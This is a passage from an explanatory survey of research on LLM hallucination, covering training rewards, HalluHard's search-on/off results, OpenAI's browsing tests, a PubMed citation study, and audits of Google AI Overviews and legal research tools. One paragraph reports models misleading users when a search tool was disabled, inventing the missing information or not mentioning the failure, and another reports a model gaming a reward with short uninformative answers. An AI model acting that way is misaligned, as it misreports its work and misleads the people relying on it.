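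The model's biographies now contained an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so most of the dropped claims were wrong. The model abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions. When instructed to guess, it was as accurate as before, so the training had not removed its ability to produce the answers. Its average score on ten tests of general skill, including mathematics and coding, was 62.2, compared with 61.6 for the original model. When β was too low, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers that were hard to contradict.

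The reward is also less strict than a test of support, because it does not penalize a claim that none of the retrieved pages mentions, even if the model invented it. The lower rate of unsupported claims suggests that the model became more careful in general, but the training did not require a source for each claim.

### A reward from the model's own attention

Jia and colleagues, whose system selects whole passages, did not use a judge to read each answer during training. They measured activity in the model's attention heads. Earlier work had found that the size of some heads' outputs differs between true and false answers. They trained a small network, the critic, to turn these sizes into a risk score, H, between 0 and 1. Its training examples were pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The whole system then trained on

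reward = word overlap with the reference answer − 0.08 × H

If two answers both have an overlap of 0.5 and their risk scores are 0.1 and 0.9, their rewards are 0.492 and 0.428.

Jia and colleagues measured the share of answers to RAGTruth questions with at least one claim that the supplied passages did not support, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| System | Answers with an unsupported claim |
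|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no passages | 76.4% |
| Fine-tuned, with passages | 53.1% |
| Best competing system (three cooperating copies, rewarded only for word overlap) | 32.0% |
| The same kind of system with the attention-based penalty | 21.2% |

Accuracy was also higher than the competing system's, by an average of 2.4 percentage points over three datasets. With two Llama models in place of Qwen, the advantage in avoiding unsupported answers was smaller, at 5.6 and 3.3 points.

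The critic's contribution to this is unclear. When Jia and colleagues removed it, they reported the effect on word overlap and accuracy, which fell by about 3 points, but not on unsupported claims. The critic had also learned to tell true answers from false ones, which is a different task from detecting unsupported ones. It ranked a false TruthfulQA answer as riskier than a true one about 76% of the time. A critic trained on RAGTruth's own labels did about as well at detecting unsupported answers (74%), but the reward did not use that critic.

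One of the paper's examples shows a drawback. The question was why a Russian grand duke's wife had died, and none of the selected passages gave a cause. The model answered "not mentioned", which was faithful to its evidence. The critic gave this answer a high risk score, and the system treated it as an error because the reference answer was "stroke". Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward would have given the same answer the maximum score, since nothing in it contradicts the evidence.

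### One answer in each design

The sample answer from the first section has four claims about jellyfish. Its two passages, from an aquarium and a forum, support the claims about nerve cells and lifespan, but the forum is wrong about lifespan. Suppose that a web search finds reliable pages on lifespan and water content but nothing on where the nerve cells sit. If each system works as its designers intended, this is what happens to each claim:

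| Claim | Selecting first (FRONT) or listed claims only (PIC-LM) | Checking afterwards (RARR) | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cells sense light and touch (true) | Keeps it | Keeps it | No penalty |
| Most live for a few hours (false) | Keeps it | Corrects it | Penalty |
| About 95% water (true) | Leaves it out | Keeps it and adds a source | No penalty |
| Nerve cells sit in one cluster (false) | Leaves it out | Keeps it | No penalty |

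FRONT and PIC-LM get the same results because both limit the answer to what the two passages contain. This removes the invented cluster, but it also removes a true fact and keeps the forum's mistake. RARR catches the mistake because it searches again and finds better pages, but it misses the cluster because no page contradicts it.

The reward, by contrast, applies to the whole answer and only during training. This answer would score 0 because of the lifespan claim. The same answer without that claim would score 1, although the claim about the cluster is still false. Over many questions the model may learn to leave out details like the cluster, but nothing checks the answer a user receives. The attention-based system is harder to predict. Its selector might discard the forum post, and its critic might associate either false claim with risk, but neither step compares the claims with the passages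 one by one.

Selecting evidence first and checking claims afterwards therefore miss different errors. A system that wrote only from selected evidence and then ran a new search on each claim would catch both false statements here, but it would still leave out the water content unless the first search had found it.

### How much comes from reading

Two of these studies measured the same base model without documents, with documents, and with documents plus further training.

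| Study and measure | No documents | Documents | Documents and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: expected short answers found on ASQA | 30.9% | 52.5% | 61.5% |
| Jia and colleagues: answers with an unsupported claim | 76.4% | 53.1% | 21.2% |

On ASQA, reading added 22 points and training another 9. It makes sense that the documents contributed more than training, because this measure counts correct facts and a model cannot state a fact it has neither learned nor read. Reading reduced unsupported claims by 23 points, and the rest of Jia and colleagues' system reduced them by another 32. The 23 is probably an overestimate, because the judge checked even the closed-book answers against the supplied passages.

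The other studies also suggest that training or a constraint reduces unsupported claims more than reading does. FRONT's citation score rose from 4.5 to 56.9 with the same passages. Slobodkin and colleagues' method made long-form answers better supported without retrieving anything new. Chen, Asai and colleagues cut the rate of unsupported claims in biographies by 30 points with a model that read no sources when it answered.

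The trained model still made only 8.6 correct claims in an average biography, because it had learned to leave out what it did not know. Documents could have supplied some of the missing facts. None of these studies tested the same model with and without documents, both before and after the extra training, so it is unclear whether the two gains add up or whether documents prevent fewer unsupported claims in a model trained to be cautious, because it already makes fewer of them.

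## The same models with web search on and off

Researchers can easily test the same commercial language model with and without documents by turning web search on or off. With search on, the model also makes more of the decisions than in most of the earlier experiments, because it writes its own queries and chooses what to use from the results.

HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, compares results with web search on and off for two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Newer models make fewer errors, but few results compare them with search on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, but that test does not compare runs with and without browsing.

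### Three-turn conversations with required citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. After the model answers one, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Outside coding, the prompt requires a citation at the end of every sentence that relies on a source.

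To limit cost, the benchmark uses 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine, and checks five randomly chosen claims from each answer in the resulting conversations, up to 1,500 claims per subject. For coding, it uses 200 conversations and evaluates each of the 600 answers as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. A coding answer fails if it names a package that does not exist, gives a wrong installation step or misuses a function.

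For the other subjects, a judge built on GPT-5-mini checks each claim in two steps:

1. Does the cited source exist, and does every detail in the citation match it?
2. Does the source fully support what the answer attributes to it?

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either step, and partial support counts as a failure. A claim with a wrong reference automatically fails the second step. Statements where the model admits it does not know, and claims whose sources the judge cannot open, do not count as hallucinations.

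HalluHard's judge searches repeatedly and reads full texts, including PDFs. SAFE, an earlier method that also checks claims by web search, often retrieves only the short extracts on a results page. One answer cited a review of hypothetical particles called leptoquarks for a claim about how they affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the extracts did not mention the decay, while HalluHard's judge opened the review and found the passage about it.

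Two people independently checked the roughly 120 claims in ten research answers. The judge's verdicts on support matched theirs about 88% of the time, more often than SAFE's did. In half of the cases where the judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to assess the claim. For law, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on support.

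The judge is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a physics reference because the answer gave the pages as 637–644 instead of the publisher's 637–645. It accepted a claim that a court opinion on the trademark "Fish-Fri" sets out a general rule about puns, although the opinion deals only with that name.

### Search halved one model's rate and cut the other's by less than a third

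These are the percentages of claims, or of answers in the case of coding, that the judge counted as hallucinations:

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
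| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

The overall average mixes rates per claim with rates per answer. Over only the three subjects with citations, search lowered the rate for Opus from 71.5% to 30.6% and for GPT-5.2-thinking from 60.9% to 45.7%. On the overall average, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 58.8% without thinking or search. Thinking lowered it by 5 points, and adding search lowered it by another 15.6.

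Nearly all of the benefit in the cited subjects came from research and medicine, where the models did worst without search. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse in law and Opus did slightly worse in coding. These differences of two or three points don't show that search did harm, because they could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. GPT-5.2's error rate in law also varied when the designers changed how long it reasoned, from 28.8% at the low setting to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Most of the rise for Opus in coding came from one of the four programming languages, Elixir, where the share of failed answers rose from 23.3% to 32.0%. Still, search gave GPT-5.2-thinking no visible help with legal cases, although there were plenty of errors to correct.

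HalluHard argues that drawing a fixed number of claims from each answer stops a model from scoring well by writing less. This is only partly true, because if a model makes only five cautious claims, the judge draws those five and passes them all. The benchmark doesn't measure how much a user would learn from each answer, so it cannot show whether search made the answers more or less informative.

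### Real papers that do not support the claim

For research questions, the designers also reported wrong references and unsupported content separately. Search cut Opus's wrong references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but the cited text still failed to support 29.5% of claims. That 29.5% includes the 7.0% with wrong references, so 22.5% of claims correctly cited a real paper that did not support them.

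| Research questions | Wrong reference | Right reference, claim not supported | No fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.3% | 16.1% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 45.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48.4% |

With search, both models almost stopped inventing references. GPT-5.2-thinking still attached unsupported claims to real papers about as often as before, but because it cited more real papers, the unsupported share of claims with a correct reference fell from 64% to 48%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

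Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from their search results. A model in this position can confirm that a paper exists and perhaps read its abstract, but it has to rely on memory or guess to describe methods or results that appear only in the full text. The judge could open the PDF, so it checked claims against text that the model had not read.

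This also suggests why Opus did so much better. It cited far more encyclopedia articles than GPT-5.2-thinking, which more often retrieved research papers, and the designers think this probably explains the difference in how often the sources supported the claims. An encyclopedia article is an ordinary web page that states its facts plainly. Opus's lower rate of unsupported claims therefore doesn't prove that it read its sources more carefully, and someone with a research question might still prefer the paper.

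The models without search also faced an unusually hard task, because they had to supply exact citations from memory. If such a model correctly writes that jellyfish sense touch with nerve cells but cites a journal article that does not exist, HalluHard counts a hallucination. With search, the model can make the same claim and cite an aquarium's website, and the claim passes. In Naboulsi's experiments, asking post-trained models for citations sharply increased fabrication, so the prompt probably caused some of the errors that search removed. The fall from 84.0% to 29.6% is a good measure of how much search helps a model to cite, but it overstates how many false statements about the world search prevents.

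### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test that counts false statements and does not require citations. The test's prompts come from two public collections. LongFact prompts request detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore prompts request biographies. An older OpenAI model, o3, lists the relevant claims in each answer, then checks them in batches of ten with a browser, marking each one true, false or unsure.

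The next table combines OpenAI's measurements with browsing off and on. Each cell gives the percentage of claims with errors, first without browsing and then with it.

| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
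| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing removed 73% to 86% of the errors in biographies for every model. On broad concepts, it removed about a third of the errors at best and made no difference for the smallest GPT-5 model, while o4-mini made slightly more errors with browsing on. This fits the account of rare facts in the first section, since biographies depend on such facts more than explanations of well-known concepts do.

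How much browsing helps also depends on how often the model is wrong without it. In biographies, browsing reduced o4-mini's errors by about 33 per hundred claims and GPT-5-thinking's by fewer than three. The five models' error rates for biographies ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% without browsing, but were within five percentage points of each other with it.

Rates around 1% are too low for this method to measure exactly. When OpenAI compared a similar grader with people on claims from real conversations, the two agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right, because it had caught errors that people missed. Still, with this much disagreement, grading errors alone could produce a difference as small as 1.1% versus 0.7%. The drops for o3 and o4-mini on biographies are much too large to be explained this way.

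Search can fail even when it is turned on. OpenAI also gave models tasks that needed a tool such as a browser, then disabled the tool or made it return errors. In this test, o3 misled the user in 61% of cases, for example by inventing the information it could not get, and GPT-5-thinking did so in 11%. In a newer OpenAI test with a missing search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave the problem unmentioned when both used their maximum reasoning effort.

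### Why one model scored 65% and 4%

Without search, GPT-5-thinking has an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, while the highest rate OpenAI reports for it is 3.7%. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the tests.

The results differ partly because the two tests count different things. OpenAI's grader checks whether a claim is true, using any source on the web. HalluHard's judge checks whether the cited source fully supports the claim. A true statement with the wrong page numbers in its citation therefore counts as correct in OpenAI's test but as a hallucination in HalluHard's.

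The questions also differ in difficulty. LongFact's are general questions written by a language model, and FActScore's are about notable people. HalluHard's questions are about particular court cases, papers and medical guidelines, where the answer may depend on a detail in one document. OpenAI's own error rates vary widely with the choice of questions. With browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 0.7% to 1.0% on the public prompts. The error rate for o3 on the representative prompts was 12.7%.

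In a separate experiment, HalluHard tested models on 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others about invented subjects. Models tended to abstain when the subject did not exist and to give wrong answers when it was real but obscure. The paper suggests that an obscure subject appears in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one does not appear at all. If so, a model that searches only when a subject is entirely unfamiliar will skip the search for real but obscure subjects, where it needs one most.

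In HalluHard's conversations about law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose from the first answer to the third. A model's earlier answers are part of its input when it writes a new one, and it sometimes repeats their mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

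We don't know how much of the gap each of these differences explains. Running OpenAI's grader on HalluHard's answers would separate the effect of scoring strictness from that of question difficulty. Until someone does this, neither 65% nor 4% is *the* hallucination rate of GPT-5-thinking, and either figure alone will badly mislead readers about the model.

### When the search misses the right paper

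In both of these tests, the model with search could fail because it never found the right page or because it misused the page it found. Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, tried to separate these causes by adding a condition in which the model received the right text directly. The task was to check claims rather than to write long answers. Two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read 100 biomedical claims from SciFact and decided whether the scientific literature supports each claim, contradicts it or does not provide enough information. Each model did this in four ways:

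- closed-book
- after one search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, using the claim's own words as the query and returning up to five abstracts
- with up to four searches, using queries that the model wrote itself
- with the abstracts that SciFact's makers had used to label the claim

The first number in each cell is for Gemini 3.1 and the second is for Gemini 3.5. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and abstention rates that Saglain reports.

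| Method | Right verdicts, all 100 claims | Of the 64 claims that the labelled abstracts settle | Of the 36 that they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 55 / 59 | 53 / 53 | 2 / 6 |
| One search | 53 / 49 | 27 / 20 | 26 / 29 |
| Repeated search | 62 / 62 | 50 / 47 | 12 / 15 |
| Abstracts supplied | 86 / 79 | 58 / 48 | 28 / 31 |

Searching once did not improve on answering from memory. The search found a labelled abstract for only 4 of the 64 claims, and the models responded to the irrelevant results by answering "not enough information" for 59% and 70% of all claims. When the models wrote their own queries, they used a few key terms, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", and found a labelled abstract about three times as often. Repeated search was the most accurate of the three realistic methods, but with only 100 claims, none of the differences among them was statistically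 significant.

The models also averaged only 1.4 and 1.7 searches per claim, though they were allowed four, and more than half the time they answered after the first search.

With the right abstracts, accuracy was 24 and 17 points higher than with repeated search, and both differences are statistically significant. Saglain concludes that the main obstacle is finding the evidence rather than reasoning about it. That is probably right for the one-search method, which almost never found the labelled paper. But the results in the third and fourth columns make the overall gap harder to interpret. On the 64 claims that the abstracts settle, the closed-book models were already right 53 times, and Gemini 3.5 was right slightly less often with the abstracts (48 times). Most of the abstracts' advantage over closed-book answers came from the other 36 claims, where the correct verdict was "not enough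 information".

That verdict applies to particular abstracts. Another paper in PubMed might settle the claim, and Saglain acknowledges that some of the models' apparent errors may reflect such evidence. A closed-book model is not shown the abstracts behind the label, so it has no basis for judging them inconclusive. Chen and colleagues' study had the same problem when it checked closed-book answers against passages that only the other answers had used.

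The instructions also differed. The single-search prompt required the models to base their verdicts only on the retrieved abstracts, but the repeated-search prompt did not, so the models could also use memory. They probably did, because they gave the right verdict on 75% of the claims that could be settled even when no search had found a labelled abstract. Some of the difference between one search and several may therefore come from letting the models use memory rather than from better queries.

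Search had a much clearer effect on the citations. Without search, the two models together cited 335 PubMed identification numbers, and 327 of them belonged to real papers. PubMed assigns these numbers roughly in sequence, so an invented one will usually match a real paper. A program that only checked whether each number exists would have passed 98% of these citations, but a third model, used as a judge, found only 3 of the 327 papers relevant to the claim. One citation for a claim about immune signalling led to an article on choosing eyeglasses for children. With repeated search, 67% of the cited papers were relevant. To test the judge, Saglain gave it 25 abstracts paired with the right claims and 25 paired with the wrong ones. It accepted 21 of the correct pairs and none of the wrong ones, so if anything it was too strict.

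## Audits of Google's AI Overviews and other search products

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above ordinary search results. Auditors outside Google cannot turn off the search step, so they can only collect finished overviews and compare them with the pages they cite. This measures how well the cited pages support claims in a product with more than two billion users, but auditors cannot tell how much reading sources first changed the result without comparable answers written without search. If the cited pages support 89% of an overview's claims, for example, the same model writing from memory might have reached 40% or 85%.

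In its May 2024 blog post *AI Overviews*, Google describes the overviews as "built to only show information that is backed up by top web results". According to the post, they therefore generally don't hallucinate as other language-model products might, and their errors usually have other causes, such as misreading the query. Google repeats the claim in a later guide, but its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

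The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes one such mistake. A man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google displayed an overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death. Just below it was a Daily Mail article about his death.

### 98,020 claims from trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested Google's claim in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 queries trending in the United States. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers saved each overview and the pages it cited, usually about eight. They then used xAI's language model Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into individual claims and compare each claim with every page the overview cited.

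| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.61% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.36% | The 2026 Oscars end at about 10:30 p.m. (A page gives that time for 2025.) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.39% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One page gives 2023.) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.66% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (The pages describe a flyby.) |
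| No cited page mentions it | 6.98% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival. |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, the share of claims without support. These claims clustered in certain overviews. All claims were supported in 41.9% of overviews, but that share would be only 22% if every overview had 13 claims, which is about the average, and each claim had an independent 89% chance of support. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported.

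The study's method accounts for some of the 11.0%. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations, so a claim taken from a YouTube video would look unsupported. About 60% of the claims that the judge marked as contradicted or unmentioned came from overviews citing at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%, which the researchers treat as a lower bound.

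That floor is probably too low. Under the study's definitions, a claim that one cited page contradicts and another supports belongs in the "pages disagree" row, which still counts as unsupported. The missing pages could therefore lead only the claims that no collected page mentioned to be reclassified as supported, and the floor would be about 6.7%.

Weather claims raised a different problem. Overviews take temperatures and wind speeds from live data feeds, but the numbers on the forecast pages they cite had changed by the time the crawler read them, often hours or days later. The judge found support for only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, although many of the rest were probably right when Google displayed them. Claims about school closures had the same problem on a smaller scale. Only 128 of the 7,583 overviews were in the climate category, so removing them all would lower the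 overall rate of unsupported claims by less than a percentage point, assuming they contain about as many claims as the others.

The judge may also have been too lenient. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two, one "clearly supported" and one "vaguer terms", the judge had overstated the support. Twenty is a small sample for the "clearly supported" verdict, which covers 85% of all claims. If one in twenty of the claims that passed lacked support, the unsupported share would be about 15%.

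When Google returned an overview for the same query on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the two versions shared on average about 16% of their combined sources. The average rate of support is therefore more informative than a verdict on any one overview.

### Better sources did not mean better support

Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the credibility of the sites an overview cited and how well its claims were supported. They scored each site's credibility from 0 to 1 by combining several ratings. The correlation between this score and support was about 0.045, so source quality accounted for roughly 0.2% of the variation in support. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same page.

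This limits what Google could gain by choosing better sites. A generator can add details that a good source doesn't contain, or accurately report a bad source, so a company would have to separately improve how it chooses sources and how its generator uses them.

The quality scores cover only about 60% of the citations, and the overviews' advantage disappeared when the researchers used a measure based on links between news sites. The audit also found that 29.8% of the cited sites did not appear anywhere on the first page of results for the same query, which casts some doubt on Google's phrase "top web results".

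### Health questions and the attached citation

In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found far less support. Over three days in September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and 3,474 overviews had usable text.

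The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. HallOumi, a small model trained to check text against documents, compared each statement with the pages cited at that point in the overview.

| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, and no cited page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
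| Undecided, because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

HallOumi could score only the 12,175 statements in the first two rows, and 47.1% of those had support. In one of the failures, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited for that advice contained it.

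HallOumi was stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, it approved 51 of the 67 that human coders judged supported (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they judged unsupported (a specificity of 90.9%). Agnoli and colleagues used these figures to correct the result:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

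The corrected rate is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction is based on few statements.

Excluding unreadable pages slightly raises the support rate. A statement that cites one readable page and one unreadable page counts as supported if the readable page backs it, but is excluded if that page does not. Before the correction for HallOumi's strictness, the rate would be 38.8% if every undecided statement counted as unsupported, and 56.5% if they all counted as supported.

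Better-supported overviews scored almost no better on medical quality. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria, and the correlation between an overview's support rate and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. HallOumi's mistakes would weaken any real correlation, so this does not prove that the two are unrelated. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, but where physicians had named specific wrong or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one.

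Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for overviews with citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be writing mainly from what it learned in training. This is possible, but Gemini may have read pages without citing them, so the uncited overviews can't be treated as closed-book answers. They also answered longer questions, which averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for the cited overviews. Agnoli and colleagues acknowledge that testing their explanation would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

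### Why one audit found 11% and the other 53%

Both audits examined the same product within six months of each other, but they differed in almost every other respect.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Health questions, many long and detailed |
| Unit | Single claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages checked | Every page the overview cited | Only the pages cited for that statement |
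| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Without support | 11.0% | 52.9%, or 43.3% after correction |

Correcting for HallOumi's strictness narrows the 42-point gap by about 10 percentage points. Even at the top of the confidence interval, 31% of the medical statements would lack support, almost three times the rate in the other audit. But nobody has run both judges on the same overviews, so any leniency in Grok's ratings could account for some of the remaining gap.

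The medical subject explains less of the gap between the two audits than it seems to. Health was the best-supported category in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 94.8%, although that figure covers only 74 overviews, and trending health searches may be much easier than HealthBench's questions. In Agnoli and colleagues' medical audit, support was higher on the least complex questions but still only 52.2%, and it was 49.9% on single questions of 44 words or fewer. Neither complexity nor length, as measured there, comes close to explaining the whole gap.

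An analysis for *The New York Times* suggests that the type of question still affects how often answers are supported. Chandler (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews* that Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, sent Google 4,326 queries from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the first section. The overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Agnoli and colleagues give the support rate in that analysis as 67%, measured with the same HallOumi model they used. That is 20 points above their own uncorrected result, though other differences between the two analyses could contribute. Chandler also reports that most of the accurate answers were "ungrounded", so even on these simple questions, correct answers often lacked adequate support.

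Which pages a claim is checked against must also affect the results, but neither audit shows how much. Suppose an overview cites a hospital's website for a claim about a drug's side effects, but the side effects appear only on a government page cited two paragraphs later. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, and Agnoli and colleagues would not. Each overview cites about eight pages, so there are many chances for a claim to be supported by a page other than the one cited for it.

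The unit of measurement could also have a large effect. If each sentence contained four claims and errors were independent, 89% support for individual claims would mean that about 63% of sentences were fully supported, which is close to the corrected medical rate. But Agnoli and colleagues counted a statement as supported when at least half of its factual sentences had support. Under that rule, 86% of statements with two four-claim sentences would pass. Neither paper reports how many claims each medical statement contained, so the size of this effect is unknown.

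HallOumi also counted a sentence as supported only if a single stretch of about 1,600 tokens from one page supported all of it, so it could mark a sentence that correctly combined two cited pages as unsupported. The human coders judged each statement against all the pages cited for it, so their verdicts should correct for some of these errors.

The papers show that the judge explains some of the gap, and give good reason to doubt that the subject or length of the questions explains most of it. They cannot separate the effect of which pages were checked from the effect of the unit of text being judged. Both teams have released their data, so someone could check the medical statements against all the pages in each overview, or run HallOumi on the general ones. Until then, the medical figure better describes how well the page linked beside a health statement supports it, while Xu and colleagues'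 figure better describes how often an overview makes a claim that none of its sources contains.

### Search engines in 2023

In the earliest large audit of such products, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) sent 1,450 queries to each of four services in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four human annotators, rather than automatic judges, assessed citation recall and precision and rated how useful each answer seemed on a scale of 1 to 5.

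| Service | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The best-known result is the average recall of 51.5% across the four services, but it rises to 65% without YouChat. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the other services answered almost all of them.

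Services with more precise citations seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96, though four services are too few to establish a general rule. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Bing Chat copied its sources most closely, which made its sentences easy to support even when they didn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

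Liu and colleagues counted every uncited factual sentence as a failure. Applying that rule to the medical audit would lower its support rate from 47.1% to 33%, or to about 40% with the correction for HallOumi. The treatment of uncited statements can therefore change a result considerably. The lower rates do not mean that search products have become worse since 2023, because the two studies used different questions and units.

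### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have made even stronger claims than Google. LexisNexis advertised that its tool provided "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) tested that tool, two from its competitor Thomson Reuters, and OpenAI's GPT-4 without documents. The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad, and people graded every answer.

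An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused the question, missed its point or left out citations for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

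These rates are per answer, so longer answers have more room for errors. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219. If errors were equally likely throughout the text, lengthening the Lexis+ AI answers to 350 words would raise their rate from 17% to about 26%. That increase would account for roughly half of the difference between the two tools.

LexisNexis could defend its slogan only by defining hallucination narrowly. When Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named and linked to a real case whose opinion was written by another judge. Other errors came from real sources that no longer stated the law. One answer on abortion relied on a case that accurately described a Supreme Court ruling, but the Court had since overturned it. Such an answer could pass a check against the cited text, so the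 researchers graded legal accuracy as well as support.

The tests date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis had released a newer version of its tool by the time the first results appeared. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research website, advises reading the study with caution for this reason. The rates should not be taken as estimates for current products.

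The study comes closer than the other audits to a closed-book comparison. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives GPT-4's hallucination rate in the study as 43%, higher than all three legal tools. Westlaw's tool also appeared to run on GPT-4, so its 33% rate is the most natural comparison. But Thomson Reuters had built a whole product around the model, and the researchers could not see which version the product used or what instructions it gave the model. They also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably discouraged it from abstaining.

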